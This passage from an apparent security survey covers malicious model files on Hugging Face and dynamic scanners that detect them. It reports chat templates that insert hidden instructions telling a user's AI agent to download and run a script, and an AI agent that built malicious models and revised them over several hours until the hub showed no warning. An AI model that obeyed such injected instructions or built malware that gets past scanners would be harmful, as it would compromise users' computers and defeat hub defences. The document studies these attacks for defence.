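The result for the older attacks suggests that the hub's scanners have kept up with at least some published research. Liu and colleagues' attacks had mostly evaded both PickleScan and Guardian, but one example isn't enough to tell how many still do. The overwritten-module result generalizes better than most results from a single upload, because every file of this type names the same approved function, and a scanner that accepts that name in one file will probably accept it in others.

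Pradhan and colleagues also report that ShadowPickle evaded four model hubs. For a hub that doesn't scan model files, "evaded" can only mean that the hub accepted the upload. The claim is a useful warning to users, but it adds little to the evidence about scanners from the Hugging Face test.

### nullifAI: a pickle in an unusual archive

Attackers had exploited a mismatch between scanner and framework on Hugging Face before most of this research appeared. In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two models on the hub that contained a reverse shell and that the hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe. The company called the technique nullifAI.

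The payload sat at the beginning of a pickle inside a PyTorch file. PyTorch normally uses ZIP archives, but these files used another compression format, and PickleScan did not look inside them. The pickle was also damaged just after the payload, so the payload would run before the pickle machine reached the damage and stopped. A scanner that expects a complete, valid pickle can fail on such a file without reporting the payload.

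A scanner that recognised the archive and examined each instruction up to the damage could have found the payload. ReversingLabs found the models with its own analysis tools, and Hugging Face removed them within a day of the company's report. The unusual compression made the attack less practical, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files until someone unpacked them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than an active attack.

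### A trojan stored after the weights

A GGUF file has no instruction for calling a function, so loading it should not run anything. In November 2026, two attackers instead tried to get the user, or the user's AI agent, to run a harmful command. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five such models from two accounts.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first account, Mir2k, uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained the model's weights followed by a Windows remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of a file that its header points to, so they ignored the extra data and the models worked normally.

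On 26 November the account changed the chat template in both models. A chat template is a small program, often stored in the model file, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The new template added a hidden instruction telling the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

The second account's three models contained no trojan, but their templates inserted a false system instruction when the user's message contained a common phrase. The instruction told an AI agent to download and run a script, which could work only if the agent could run commands on the user's computer.

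Comparing a GGUF file's length with the position where its last tensor ends can reveal data hidden after the weights. The file's header and tensor table give that position. If the last tensor ends 5,006 million bytes into a file that is 5,018 million bytes long, the remaining 12 million bytes belong to no tensor and need an explanation. The safetensors loader makes a similar check and rejects any file whose tensors don't fill it exactly.

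Antivirus scanning is less reliable here. The trojan in the first model was uncompressed, so a scanner that read the whole file might have recognised it, but one that read only the last few kilobytes would have read only filler. Compression removed the recognisable patterns from the second copy. File size may also be an obstacle. In *ClamAV*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user wrote that the standard program can't scan files larger than 2 GB, and many GGUF models exceed that.

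Catching the malicious templates requires reading them and checking whether they add instructions that the user never sees. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, checks both the templates and the hidden data without running the model. Moving to safetensors would prevent only half of the attack, since models in that format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

Dynamic analysis might not help much either. When a user loads one of the Mir2k models, the program puts the weights in memory, as it would for any other model, and the model then answers with text. Neither step needs to make a suspicious system call, even if the text is a dangerous command. The harmful activity begins when a person pastes the command into another program, and a tool that monitors only the model would not detect it. A test of the second account's models would need an agent with permission to run commands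 and a prompt containing the right phrase.

Any verdict also holds only until the template changes. Someone who inspected a Mir2k template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it, although the trojan was already in the file. Hugging Face scans each new version, but users need to check the version they load.

Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads by 27 November, when all five models were still online. The article's title calls them victims, but its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies from before 26 November contain the trojan without the template that activates it. Infection also required a Windows user to run a strange command, so probably far fewer than 2,428 computers were infected, and possibly none. Faisal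 reports that Hugging Face later disabled the models, but a copy of one remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

### Models built by an AI agent

In *The Agent That Robbed Itself* (24 November 2026), JFrog reported a different kind of attack. Its researchers concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested a set of malicious models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes their findings in detail. The agent was part of ARTEX, a system for carrying out attacks with language models. Criminals had already used ARTEX to steal passwords and signing certificates, according to Ofonagoro's *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (2026). Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

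The first model was disguised as a version of Llama, a well-known language model. Its payload was in three places: Python files that would run if a user agreed to trust the model's own code, two pickle files (one in an old PyTorch format), and a chat template written to escape the sandbox in which templates run. The payload collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face.

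Existing protections covered much of this. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks the two pickles, and the Transformers library restricts what templates can do. Neither protects someone who has agreed to run the repository's Python files, so a check would have to read those files as well as the model. Network monitoring might also be harder than usual, because a connection to Hugging Face looks normal on a computer that downloads models from it.

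Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine that had made it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. They included a key for a language model service, a database password and the agent's list of tasks, which allowed JFrog to work out that the agent had built the model.

Over the next few hours, the same account uploaded nine malformed repositories that tested how a library loads tokenizers, the components that split text into pieces for a model. It then published a second malicious model, which had no weights and relied on Python files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

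The sequence resembles the behaviour of the attacker Ali and Case assume, who tests files against the hub's defences and changes the files. The agent may have dropped the pickles to avoid scanners, or it may have been trying another method. It took about five hours to get from the first model to one that drew no warning. Repeating this under a new account would take little effort.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

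These incidents show that people use compressed archives, chat templates and repository code to attack users of real hubs. They don't show how common such attacks are, because we know only about the ones that somebody noticed. The reverse shell that Ali and Case found in March 2026 might have stayed online much longer if they had not been running a dynamic tool on new uploads.

Düzgün's scan covered all 3.27 million public model repositories, and the five malicious models it found amount to about one in 650,000. Only 226,310 of those repositories contained GGUF files, and among these the rate is about one in 45,000. Both rates reflect only what one set of checks found on one day. The scan took place on 26 November, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's repositories, so those could not appear in its results. When a hub removes malware quickly, a one-day scan understates how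 much of it users are exposed to over a month.

Download counts can mislead in the other direction. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a script that fetched password-stealing software. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository had reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, and that those numbers were suspected of being inflated. This is a problem for researchers as well as users, because several scanner test sets treat a model's popularity as evidence that it is harmless.

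## How dynamic analysis works on a model file

When a program's code is too well disguised to read, malware analysts often run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting damage, and record what it does. They mostly record system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system. A program can calculate in its own memory without system calls, but it needs them to open a file, connect to another computer or start another program. Code that steals a password file must make a system call to open that file, however well the attacker has hidden the code. The call then appears in the trace, the ordered list of system calls that the program made.

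*Learning Fast and Slow* (2017) proposes a malware detector of this kind and traces most such work to research by Forrest and colleagues on detecting attacks through system calls. Later systems ran malware in virtual environments and recorded its calls, and researchers trained classifiers to sort the samples into families. *Dynamic Analysis of Executables to Detect and Characterize Malware* (2017) describes the usual steps: intercept a program's system calls, save them to a file, convert them to numbers, and feed these to a classifier. The study's classifiers had an average precision of 93% and a recall of 88%.

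### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

A detector can judge a trace in two ways. Misuse detection compares the trace with patterns of known attacks, much as a denylist scanner checks function names against a list, so it tends to miss new kinds of attack. Anomaly detection compares the trace with a profile of normal behaviour and reports any deviation. It can catch new kinds of attack, but it has a reputation for false alarms on general software.

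Digregorio and colleagues attribute those false alarms to the variety of ordinary programs. A text editor should write to the file its user has opened, but not to the system's list of user accounts. But two editors may keep temporary files in different places, and a web browser or a backup program does many things that no editor would. A profile broad enough to cover all of these programs leaves little that counts as unusual, while a narrow profile raises an alarm whenever someone installs a new program.

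RE-MOAT, the tool that Digregorio and colleagues built, rests on the argument that models vary much less than ordinary programs, because all PyTorch models are inputs to the same program. PyTorch opens the file, reads it, sets aside memory and fills it with weights, whether the model translates text or recognises birds. A model's behaviour can vary only within what its framework can do. The framework also works in a few distinct lifecycle phases (loading, inference and training), each with its own typical requests to the operating system. One short list of expected actions for each combination of framework and phase should therefore work for thousands of models.

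The argument can be stated with sets. Let A be all the actions by which software can affect or consult the computer it runs on. For a given framework and phase, the expected actions A_exp are a subset of A, and everything else is unexpected:

A_unexp = A \ A_exp

Malicious actions, A_mal, are those meant to harm the system, and Digregorio and colleagues define them as a subset of A_unexp. RE-MOAT reports every action in A_unexp. Its false alarms are unexpected but harmless actions, so its designers want A_unexp to be as small as possible while still containing all of A_mal. A_unexp contains A_mal by definition, but in practice this depends on how carefully someone wrote the list of expected actions. RE-MOAT will miss a payload that does harm using only actions on that list.

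An action in this scheme includes its context, so that reading the model file and reading a private key are different actions. The list for loading a PyTorch model is short:

| Kind of action | What RE-MOAT permits |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Files in the Python installation and in the model's folder |
| Changing files | Temporary files that PyTorch uses while loading |
| Using devices | Printing to the screen, including error messages |
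| Changing the process's own state | Anything |
| Asking for system information | The time |

The list of allowed actions doesn't include opening network connections or starting new programs, so either one counts as a violation. RE-MOAT doesn't flag payloads that only display a message, because printing is allowed.

The list for Keras is longer, partly because Keras runs `uname`, a small program that reports the type of operating system. RE-MOAT permits `uname` at four exact locations, which is safer than letting Keras start programs in general. The current version has separate lists for loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and one for inference in TensorFlow. Each of the five lists has between 4 and 21 entries, but because they overlap, there are only 27 different entries.

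To write the lists, Digregorio and colleagues ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked by hand whether an untrusted file could abuse each new action. If so, they described the action more narrowly, for example by permitting particular files instead of a whole folder. They finished the lists before testing any malicious model.

The lists needed no changes when the researchers later switched between two versions of PyTorch and two of Keras, or installed ten additional libraries. This is good evidence for the central argument, at least for these frameworks. The evidence is weaker for models with unusual code of their own, since a harmless model that fetches a missing file from the internet while loading would also break the rules.

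### ModelTracer: a few suspicious calls

The oldest of the four tools in this literature uses the simplest form of misuse detection. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes this tool, a tracer that later papers call ModelTracer. It loads a model inside a Docker container, which separates the model's processes and files from the rest of the machine. It turns on Python's built-in tracing, which records calls between Python functions, only while the model loads. Many libraries contain compiled code that Python cannot trace, so ModelTracer also records system calls with strace, a standard Linux tool.

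ModelTracer then searches the combined record for four system calls: `socket`, which prepares a network connection; `connect`, which makes one; `execve`, which starts a program; and `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions. It also looks for Python's `exec` and `eval`. In the original study, one researcher reviewed every model in which any of these appeared, and a more senior colleague checked the review.

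ModelTracer flagged 86 of 12,973 models, and the review found that 72 of them were harmless. All 72 had opened a socket on the computer's own internal address and closed it immediately. Casey and colleagues suspected that this was a test of the networking software. Another possible cause is a package starting up, as in ModelTracer's false alarm on the mislabelled sentiment model, in which case most of its alarms were unrelated to the models themselves.

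This may also explain why Pradhan and colleagues saw no false alarms from ModelTracer. Whether a start-up socket appears in a trace depends on which packages are installed on the test machine and whether they have already started, so the same models could easily produce a different result on another setup.

A short list of calls also misses attacks, such as the PickleBench payloads that only read and printed information. Adding read and write calls to the list would not help, because every model makes them. ModelTracer would need to check which file each call refers to, and the original version left that judgement to the human reviewer.

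### DynaHug: learning what benign traces look like

DynaHug replaces the hand-written list with a classifier trained on ordinary models. The three researchers behind PickleBench built it and describe it in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026). They assume that models made for the same task make similar system calls in similar numbers, and that a malicious model will stand out from them.

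DynaHug trains its detector for text-generation models on 80% of the 2,000 most-liked models that Hugging Face lists under that task. It loads each model with PyTorch in a Docker container while strace counts the system calls. For every system call that Linux offers, DynaHug records whether the model made it and how many times. It also rescales the counts so that calls that models make thousands of times don't outweigh the rare ones.

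The call counts go to a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that needs examples of only one class. This suits the problem because harmless models are plentiful and malicious ones are rare. The classifier treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its call counts, and it draws a boundary around the region where most of the training points lie. One setting limits the share of training models that the boundary may leave out. The classifier labels any new model outside the boundary as malicious.

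When Nambiar and colleagues gave the classifier only the presence or absence of each call, it caught 83% of the malicious models in their test. Adding the number of times each call was made raised this to 99%, with one false alarm among 2,025 benign models. Adding the order of calls reduced the misses from 14 to 1 but increased the false alarms from 1 to 33.

However, DynaHug ignores the arguments of the calls, so opening a private key and opening the model's own settings file each add one to the same count. The three features that most influenced its verdicts on malicious models were the counts of `set_robust_list`, `clone` and `futex`, calls that Linux programs use to start or coordinate threads and processes. The classifier therefore seems to have learned mainly that malicious models start extra processes. Reverse shells and payloads that run commands do this, and they made up much of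 the test. A payload that only read one file within the existing process might not change the counts enough for the model to be classified as malicious.

The detector also depends on malicious examples more than the term "one-class" implies. Nambiar and colleagues chose its settings by comparing scores on a validation set that was half malicious. The malicious files contained payloads from the same collection as many of the files in the final test, so the 99% may be somewhat inflated. But DynaHug also caught 986 of the 1,000 test files with payloads from another source, which suggests that the effect was small.

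Sorting models by task helped only a little in the researchers' own comparison. The text-generation detector wrongly flagged 4 of 200 benign models, compared with 9 of 200 for a detector trained on popular models of all kinds. The test machine may matter more. Nambiar and colleagues warn that strace's output varies with the software environment and available hardware resources, which is one reason they use a fixed container. A classifier trained on one machine's counts could flag every model as abnormal on another. This may be partly why DynaHug flagged every file Ali and Case gave it.

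### RE-MOAT: watching one call at a time

RE-MOAT also looks for departures from normal behaviour, but it compares individual actions with its written lists and traces for as short a time as possible. A control program first imports the framework, checks for a graphics processor, and lets the necessary libraries finish starting up. It then sends a signal to turn tracing on, makes a single framework call, such as the one that loads a PyTorch model, and sends a second signal to turn tracing off.

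While tracing is on, the process pauses at each system call so that RE-MOAT can inspect the call and its arguments. RE-MOAT uses the arguments to translate the call into an action, because one system call can serve several purposes. For example, Linux programs use `mmap` both to obtain memory and to read a file, and `clone` to start either a thread or a separate process. RE-MOAT then looks for the action in the list for that framework and phase. If the action isn't there, RE-MOAT records a violation with details such as the file path.

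The short window keeps harmless sockets opened during start-up out of the trace. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that they had to arrange about 20 start-up steps to do this.

This approach also leaves a gap, because the window would exclude code that a package runs when first imported and anything a payload does after the framework call has returned. Digregorio and colleagues assume that the installed framework is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a scanner that sets up its own machine. That assumption would be less safe if the scanner also installed whatever packages a model's instructions required, as it might have to do to observe an attack like ShadowPickle's overwritten module.

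### Which calls belong to the model?

A dynamic scanner has to find the payload's few system calls among many others. Ali and Case report that a single call to PyTorch's loading function can generate thousands of them, which come from the framework, the start-up of the graphics processor, other packages, and the part of Linux that connects programs to shared libraries. The operating system records which process and thread made each call but not why. For example, a framework may read a description of the computer's processor to choose the fastest way to multiply matrices, and a spying payload may make an identical-looking request for the same file to learn about its victim.

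Frameworks also spread their work over several threads and processes, which makes it harder to trace a call to its cause. A framework may reuse a pool of threads for different tasks, so the thread that made a suspicious call may have been doing something unrelated a moment earlier. Each new process gets a new process ID, and an individual call doesn't identify the model that led to it.

Of the other three tools, ModelTracer leaves this question to a person. DynaHug treats the background calls as normal behaviour and learns their usual counts. RE-MOAT removes start-up activity but does not distinguish the framework's remaining actions from the model's, because an attacker can do harm through the framework's own code. An unexpected action therefore deserves attention whichever code it came from.

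### ModelShield: from framework call to attack pattern

ModelShield, Ali and Case's tool, tries to attribute each system call to the framework operation that caused it. It wraps the loading and inference functions of 17 frameworks in hooks, which do some extra work and then run the original function. When someone loads a model, the hook records an identifier and the current phase under the current thread's number, in a table it shares with the kernel, the core of the operating system.

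The second part of ModelShield is a small monitoring program that runs inside the Linux kernel, using a feature called eBPF. At each system call it monitors, the program looks up the calling thread in the shared table and adds the identifier found there to its record of the call. When a thread starts another thread or a new process, the program copies the table entry to the new one. ModelShield also intercepts the step at which Python hands work to a pool of threads, so that a reused thread doesn't keep an old identifier. If a record still has no identifier, ModelShield tries to work out its origin by tracing which threads and processes started which others.

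The kernel program adds information that some records need to be useful. Programs refer to open files by number, so it stores the path that each number stands for. It also saves the remote address for network connections. RE-MOAT's tracing method, unlike eBPF, has to interrupt the monitored process at every call. Ali and Case chose eBPF partly because the monitored process cannot detect it.

Each label links a system call to a particular loading or inference operation, or to a process that the operation started. The labels don't show whether the framework or the payload made the call, because both run inside the same operation and get the same label. If every other method fails, ModelShield assigns the record to the model it is analysing at the time. The labels work well for separating loading from inference and for following a payload into new processes, but within one operation ModelShield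 has to rely on its attack patterns to separate harmful activity from the framework's.

These 195 patterns fall into eight classes. The largest, with 83 patterns, covers the theft of sensitive information. The others cover hidden ways to regain access, tampering with the system, running malicious code, remote control, raising the attacker's privileges, encrypting files for ransom, and mining cryptocurrency. Ali and Case derived the patterns from reported malicious models and known attack techniques, and linked each class to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of such techniques.

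Each pattern is a series of steps that must occur in order. One pattern for stolen credentials requires a process to open a private key, read it, connect to an outside address and send data there. Unrelated events could occur in that order by chance, so ModelShield also checks that the process reads the same file it opened and sends data over the same connection it made. It also compares the amount of data read with the amount sent. If a payload reads 3,000 bytes and sends them in Base64, a common way of writing data as text, it will send about 4,000 bytes, so a later transmission of two million bytes would probably be unrelated.

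This is misuse detection, with much more context than ModelTracer uses. The context helps avoid false alarms when a framework accesses a sensitive file by accident, because ModelShield generally raises an alarm only after a further step, such as sending the contents out. RE-MOAT would report the file access at once, because the path is not on its list. RE-MOAT's rule is clearly safer against a payload that reads a private key while loading and then stops.

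ModelShield's patterns need additions, like any collection of known attacks. To find them, Ali and Case gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the traces of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as benign, and reviewed by hand whatever it flagged. The search found one payload that ran a standard program for creating an empty file, which led to the 195th pattern. GPT-5.5 also flagged harmless models, in one case with high confidence because Python had searched its folders twice. Nobody checked the unflagged traces by hand, so the single addition could mean that the patterns already cover most of what attackers do on the hub, or that GPT-5.5 missed other attacks.

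### A reverse shell in four processes

Ali and Case published the trace of a reverse shell they found on Hugging Face in March 2026, and it shows how the parts of ModelShield work together. The repository supposedly held a version of Qwen2, a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. A human reader would find that suspicious, but ModelShield's preliminary check missed it because it looks for files under one kilobyte. The pickle inside contained a single function call, which ran a system command.

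| Process | What it did | What ModelShield recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Python | Read the model file, unpacked its old-style archive into a temporary folder, read the pickle, and started a second process | A loading operation, with an identifier |
| 2. Intermediate process | Loaded basic system libraries and started a third process | A link to the loading operation |
| 3. Shell | Turned into bash, a common Linux shell, looked up system information, and started a fourth process | A match for running malicious code |
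| 4. Copy of the shell | Opened a network socket and tried to connect to a remote address | A match for remote control |

The first process begins like any other PyTorch load. ModelShield's hook labels the operation, and the trace shows Python opening the model file and reading it in pieces. PyTorch then recognises the old archive format and writes the contents to a temporary folder. It also looks up the current user by reading the system's list of accounts. This is part of unpacking the archive, though in another context it could be the start of a theft. The last piece of the pickle that Python reads is 110 bytes long and contains the instruction that calls the function. Immediately afterwards, Python starts a new process.

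The payload connects to the network only from a bash process, three processes after the one that loaded the model. This bash process never opened the model file, so someone who saw only that process would know that a shell had contacted an unfamiliar address but would have no reason to link this to a language model. ModelShield can link the two because it passed on a label each time one process started another. The identifier in the trace changes when the payload starts, but ModelShield records how the new identifier relates to the old one.

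The trace ends with two error messages from the shell, so the connection probably failed. ModelShield had already recorded the attempt, which shows that a dynamic scanner can detect some attacks even when the attacker's server is offline.

ModelShield's patterns and labels are less precise than they first appear. In its main example of a reverse-shell pattern, a program connects to a remote address, redirects its input and output to the connection, and then starts a shell. In this attack, the shell started first and made the connection itself, so a more general pattern for outside connections presumably caught it. ModelShield also labelled the last three processes as part of the execution phase, although loading the model triggered the payload, so its reports are less reliable about when an attack happened than about what happened.

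Simpler tracking would probably have been enough to raise an alarm about this attack. Starting a new process violates RE-MOAT's list for loading PyTorch models, and ModelTracer looks for both the start of a program and the network connection. ModelShield's extra tracking is more useful for explaining an alarm, since it shows an analyst the whole chain from the model file to the remote address.

### What a dynamic scanner needs

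Unlike a static scanner, which needs only the file, a dynamic scanner has to run the model, and a missing package can prevent that. Casey and colleagues added a harmless test payload to 10,528 model files and loaded them. The payload failed to run in 432 (4%), mainly because a library was missing or had the wrong version. A malicious model that fails in this way leaves a clean trace, as happened in five of ModelShield's misses on the PickleBall files. RE-MOAT therefore sets aside models with missing packages during large scans and gives no verdict on them, which is less misleading than passing them.

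Building a separate environment for every model would take too much time and storage, and many repositories don't list their dependencies. Ali and Case therefore prepared five environments: one for newer versions of PyTorch, one for older versions, and one each for TensorFlow, ONNX and traditional machine-learning libraries. ModelShield chooses one based on the model's format and description. The five environments cover the frameworks used by 99.8% of the models Ali and Case scanned, but a model that uses a supported framework can still need a package that isn't installed.

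A scanner that watches inference must also give the model an input. ModelShield checks the model's settings for details such as the expected image size or the vocabulary size. If it finds none, it uses typical values for the framework or infers the type of model from words in the folder name. It then generates a suitable input, such as a random image, a series of token IDs or a sound wave. This is enough to run a payload that acts whenever someone uses the model, but it will rarely trigger one that waits for a particular phrase or picture. None of the four tools runs a model through training, although Digregorio and colleagues include training among the phases that an attacker could exploit.

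The scanner must also let the attack happen. Digregorio and colleagues switched off PyTorch's weights-only mode and Keras's safe mode during their tests because these protections can stop a payload before it does anything observable, and because users sometimes turn them off too. Letting payloads run makes isolation essential. ModelTracer and DynaHug use containers, which share the host's kernel and so give weaker protection than a virtual machine, which has its own. Ali and Case used ModelShield inside virtual machines that held no sensitive data. It runs each model in a separate process with limits on computing time, memory, open files and the number of new processes. Its monitor stays outside that process and records continuously, so a payload that crashes the model does not erase the evidence.

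The static scanner *DITTO* avoids some of these demands by not running the payload itself. It lets the framework unpack the file normally, so it reaches the same pickle that a user's computer would. It then intercepts the pickle and works through the instructions in an emulator, which follows their effects without carrying out the dangerous operations. Unusual archives should therefore cause fewer problems for it than for other static scanners, and it can examine a payload that would do nothing on the test machine. But it has to infer what a function would do, and it covers only the pickle format and only what happens during loading.

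All four dynamic tools run on Linux, and RE-MOAT also requires an x86-64 processor. Most machine-learning work happens on Linux, but a payload written for Windows will usually fail there and look harmless. Windows has different system calls, so covering it would require changes to the tools as well as a second test machine. RE-MOAT would need a new translation from calls to actions, and ModelShield would need a new way to record the calls.

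Finally, these tools need maintenance. Digregorio and colleagues found that an experienced analyst needs between 10 minutes and 3 hours to decide whether a previously unseen action is legitimate. They estimate that adding a new framework to RE-MOAT, for both loading and inference, takes one or two working days for someone with at least three years of experience in machine learning and security. For DynaHug, each new task means collecting and running about 2,000 more models, though with less expert judgement. ModelShield needs hooks for each new framework and a human review of each new pattern. One or two days per framework is a modest amount of work for a large hub, particularly if the lists stay valid across versions. The work could increase if a framework's developers often changed how it uses files or starts processes, since each change might produce false alarms until an analyst had examined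 it.

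## Controlled tests of dynamic analysis against evasion

Most tricks for getting a file past a static scanner change the file but not what the payload does, so dynamic tools should do well against them, and in controlled tests they do. An attacker who expects a dynamic tool will instead try to keep the payload from doing anything malicious while the tool is monitoring it. Researchers have tested this kind of evasion much less.

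### ModelShield on 29 published variants

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on the 25 pickle variants they had used to retest the static scanners and added four attacks on TensorFlow. ModelShield detected all 29, while the four static scanners together caught 20 of the 25 pickle files.

All 25 pickle files carried the same payload, which accesses an SSH private key, a file that can let its holder log in to other computers. Ali and Case chose this payload because it leaves a clear trace. The test varies where the attacker hides the payload, but not what it does. For an attack to be detected, the framework had to open the container, the function had to run, and ModelShield had to recognise the same kind of behaviour each time. For a tool that looks only at behaviour, this is close to repeating a single test 25 times.

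Another payload could have given a different result. In a sample of models from Hugging Face, ModelShield missed a malicious model that read a sensitive file and did nothing else harmful. The test payload also did little more than access a key, so it isn't obvious why ModelShield caught it but missed the Hugging Face model. Some of ModelShield's patterns, such as a separate command reading a credentials file, require no further step. The test files may have matched one of these, but Ali and Case list the matching patterns only for the TensorFlow attacks.

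### TensorAbuse: harm through TensorFlow's own operations

Zhu and colleagues published the TensorFlow attacks in 2025 under the name TensorAbuse. The attacks put TensorFlow's own operations, such as those for reading files or sending data, in the model's graph, so the harm occurs during inference, while the model computes its answer.

PickleScan and Fickling cannot read this format. ModelScan flagged two of the four attacks and ModelAudit flagged all four, but both gave identical warnings about harmless models containing the same operations. Ali and Case therefore did not count these warnings as detections, though they were less strict with Fickling's alarms on the pickle variants.

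ModelShield's reports on the four attacks are more specific:

| Attack | What the model does | What ModelShield reported |
|---|---|---|
| File leak | Reads a private key and sends it to the attacker | Theft of the key, theft of hardware information, outside connection |
| IP exposure | Contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's internet address | Theft of hardware information, outside connection |
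| Shell access | Adds the attacker's key to those that can log in | Change to the login keys, outside connection |
| Code execution | Writes a file of code that may run later | Script placed in a temporary folder |

ModelShield's report on the IP exposure attack looks partly wrong. Digregorio and colleagues describe the attack as contacting a server, not stealing hardware information. TensorFlow probably read the processor description for its own purposes, and ModelShield then linked that read to the connection that followed. If so, a harmless TensorFlow model that contacts a server might trigger the same alert. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless PickleBall files, but that doesn't rule out this possibility because all of those files are pickles.

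RE-MOAT also detected all four attacks during inference. ModelTracer and DynaHug would have had no chance, since they watch only loading.

### RE-MOAT on exploits it had no rules for

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether RE-MOAT would catch an attack through an unreported flaw. They simulated this with published flaws, using older framework versions that still had them or switching off the later protections. RE-MOAT has no rules for particular flaws, so a published flaw tests it in much the same way as an undiscovered one.

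The researchers searched CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, for entries on Keras and PyTorch and kept the eight that fit their threat model. For each flaw, they built as many of the four TensorAbuse attacks as the flaw allowed, or the closest partial version. They added the original TensorAbuse files and four attacks that used a Keras problem that was not yet public.

| Source of the exploit | Files | When the attack runs |
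|---|---|---|
| Five Keras flaws that allow all four attacks | 20 | Loading |
| Two Keras flaws that allow part of one attack | 2 | Loading |
| One PyTorch flaw that allows part of one attack | 1 | Inference |
| Unpublished Keras problem | 4 | Inference |
| TensorAbuse | 4 | Inference |

RE-MOAT detected all 31 without any change to its lists of expected actions.

They had found the unpublished problem while running harmless models, when RE-MOAT's reports showed that one type of Keras layer loads a second model, in TensorFlow's format, from outside the file. That second model can contain a TensorAbuse attack, which then runs despite Keras's safe mode. The Keras developers confirmed the problem and said they already knew of it internally. This is good evidence, separate from the detection rate, that detailed reports of unexpected actions are useful to an analyst.

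The perfect score is a little less impressive than the number of files suggests. The exploits use ten routes into the system but serve only four goals. Each goal involves contacting a server or accessing files that a model doesn't need. RE-MOAT's short lists forbid both, so it will almost certainly detect any such exploit that runs inside the monitored window. The designers also knew what these attacks do, since their team had discovered some of the Keras flaws.

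A simpler tool might also have done well on these files, though the researchers ran no other tool on them. Of the 31 files, 21 contact an outside server, 15 of them during loading. A tool that watches for the four system calls ModelTracer treats as suspicious could in principle have caught those 15.

The researchers also chose the framework version by hand so that each exploit would work. Hub operators don't know which version an uploaded file targets. If Keras has already fixed a flaw, an exploit for it will fail on a scanner running the latest version and leave a clean trace, but it still endangers users who haven't updated. An undiscovered flaw is easier to handle in this respect because the latest version still has it. Digregorio and colleagues suggest keeping environments with several framework versions and choosing between them automatically, which RE-MOAT does not yet do.

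### DynaHug's own evaluation

Nambiar and colleagues tested DynaHug on models for text generation, text classification and feature extraction (turning an input into a list of numbers that other programs can compare), with a separate classifier for each task. They made most of the malicious files by injecting payloads into ordinary models. Half of these payloads came from MalHug's real malicious models, and the other half were reverse shells and similar commands that run through packages from PyPI.

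| Task | Real malicious models caught | Injected models caught | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 25 of 25 | 1,986 of 2,000 | 1 of 2,025 |
| Text classification | 4 of 4 | 1,985 of 2,000 | 28 of 2,004 |
| Feature extraction | 13 of 17 | 1,994 of 2,000 | 18 of 2,017 |

Recall is above 99% for every task, but this figure almost entirely reflects injected files. For feature extraction, DynaHug missed 4 of the 17 real malicious models, yet overall recall was still 99.5%. The paper's text gives 92.8% as the lowest detection rate for real malicious models, but 13 of 17 is only 76%. About half of the 25 real text-generation models had also been used to choose the classifier's settings, so they were not independent test data.

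The researchers compared DynaHug with other detectors on the text-generation files. They also gave the system call traces to two language models and asked for a verdict.

| Detector | Malicious models caught (of 2,025) | Benign models flagged (of 2,025) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 1,067 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 1,067 | 0 |
| Fickling | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| ModelTracer | 1,760 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), reading traces | 2,010 | 1,337 |
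| GPT-5.2, reading traces | 1,804 | 12 |
| DynaHug | 2,011 | 1 |

Nambiar and colleagues describe DynaHug as up to 44% more effective than its rivals. The 44% comes from comparing its F1 score of 99.6% with the 69.0% of PickleScan and ModelScan. Both scanners caught every file with a MalHug payload but only 44 of the 1,000 with a PyPI payload, so the size of the gap depends on how many files of each kind the test contains. DynaHug's F1 score is about 7% higher than that of ModelTracer, the other dynamic tool.

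The PyPI files are probably not new evidence either. ModelTracer detected 907 of them, which is also the number that Pradhan and colleagues, the same three researchers, report for the PyPI files in PickleBench. GPT-5.2 did fairly well for a general-purpose model not trained on such traces, and newer models may well do better.

Ali and Case later tried DynaHug on 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face. PyTorch's loading function, which DynaHug relies on, failed on 32 of them before any payload ran, because they were in other formats. Ali and Case excluded four of the remaining nine because they judged that those models acted only during inference. One of the four is the reverse shell from March 2026, whose payload ran during loading, so six models were within DynaHug's scope. That small share has more to do with the formats and phases DynaHug covers than with its classifier.

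### Payloads that stay quiet under observation

In nearly all these tests, the payload ran as soon as it could. A dynamic tool has nothing to detect if the payload stays inactive during monitoring, which can happen in several ways.

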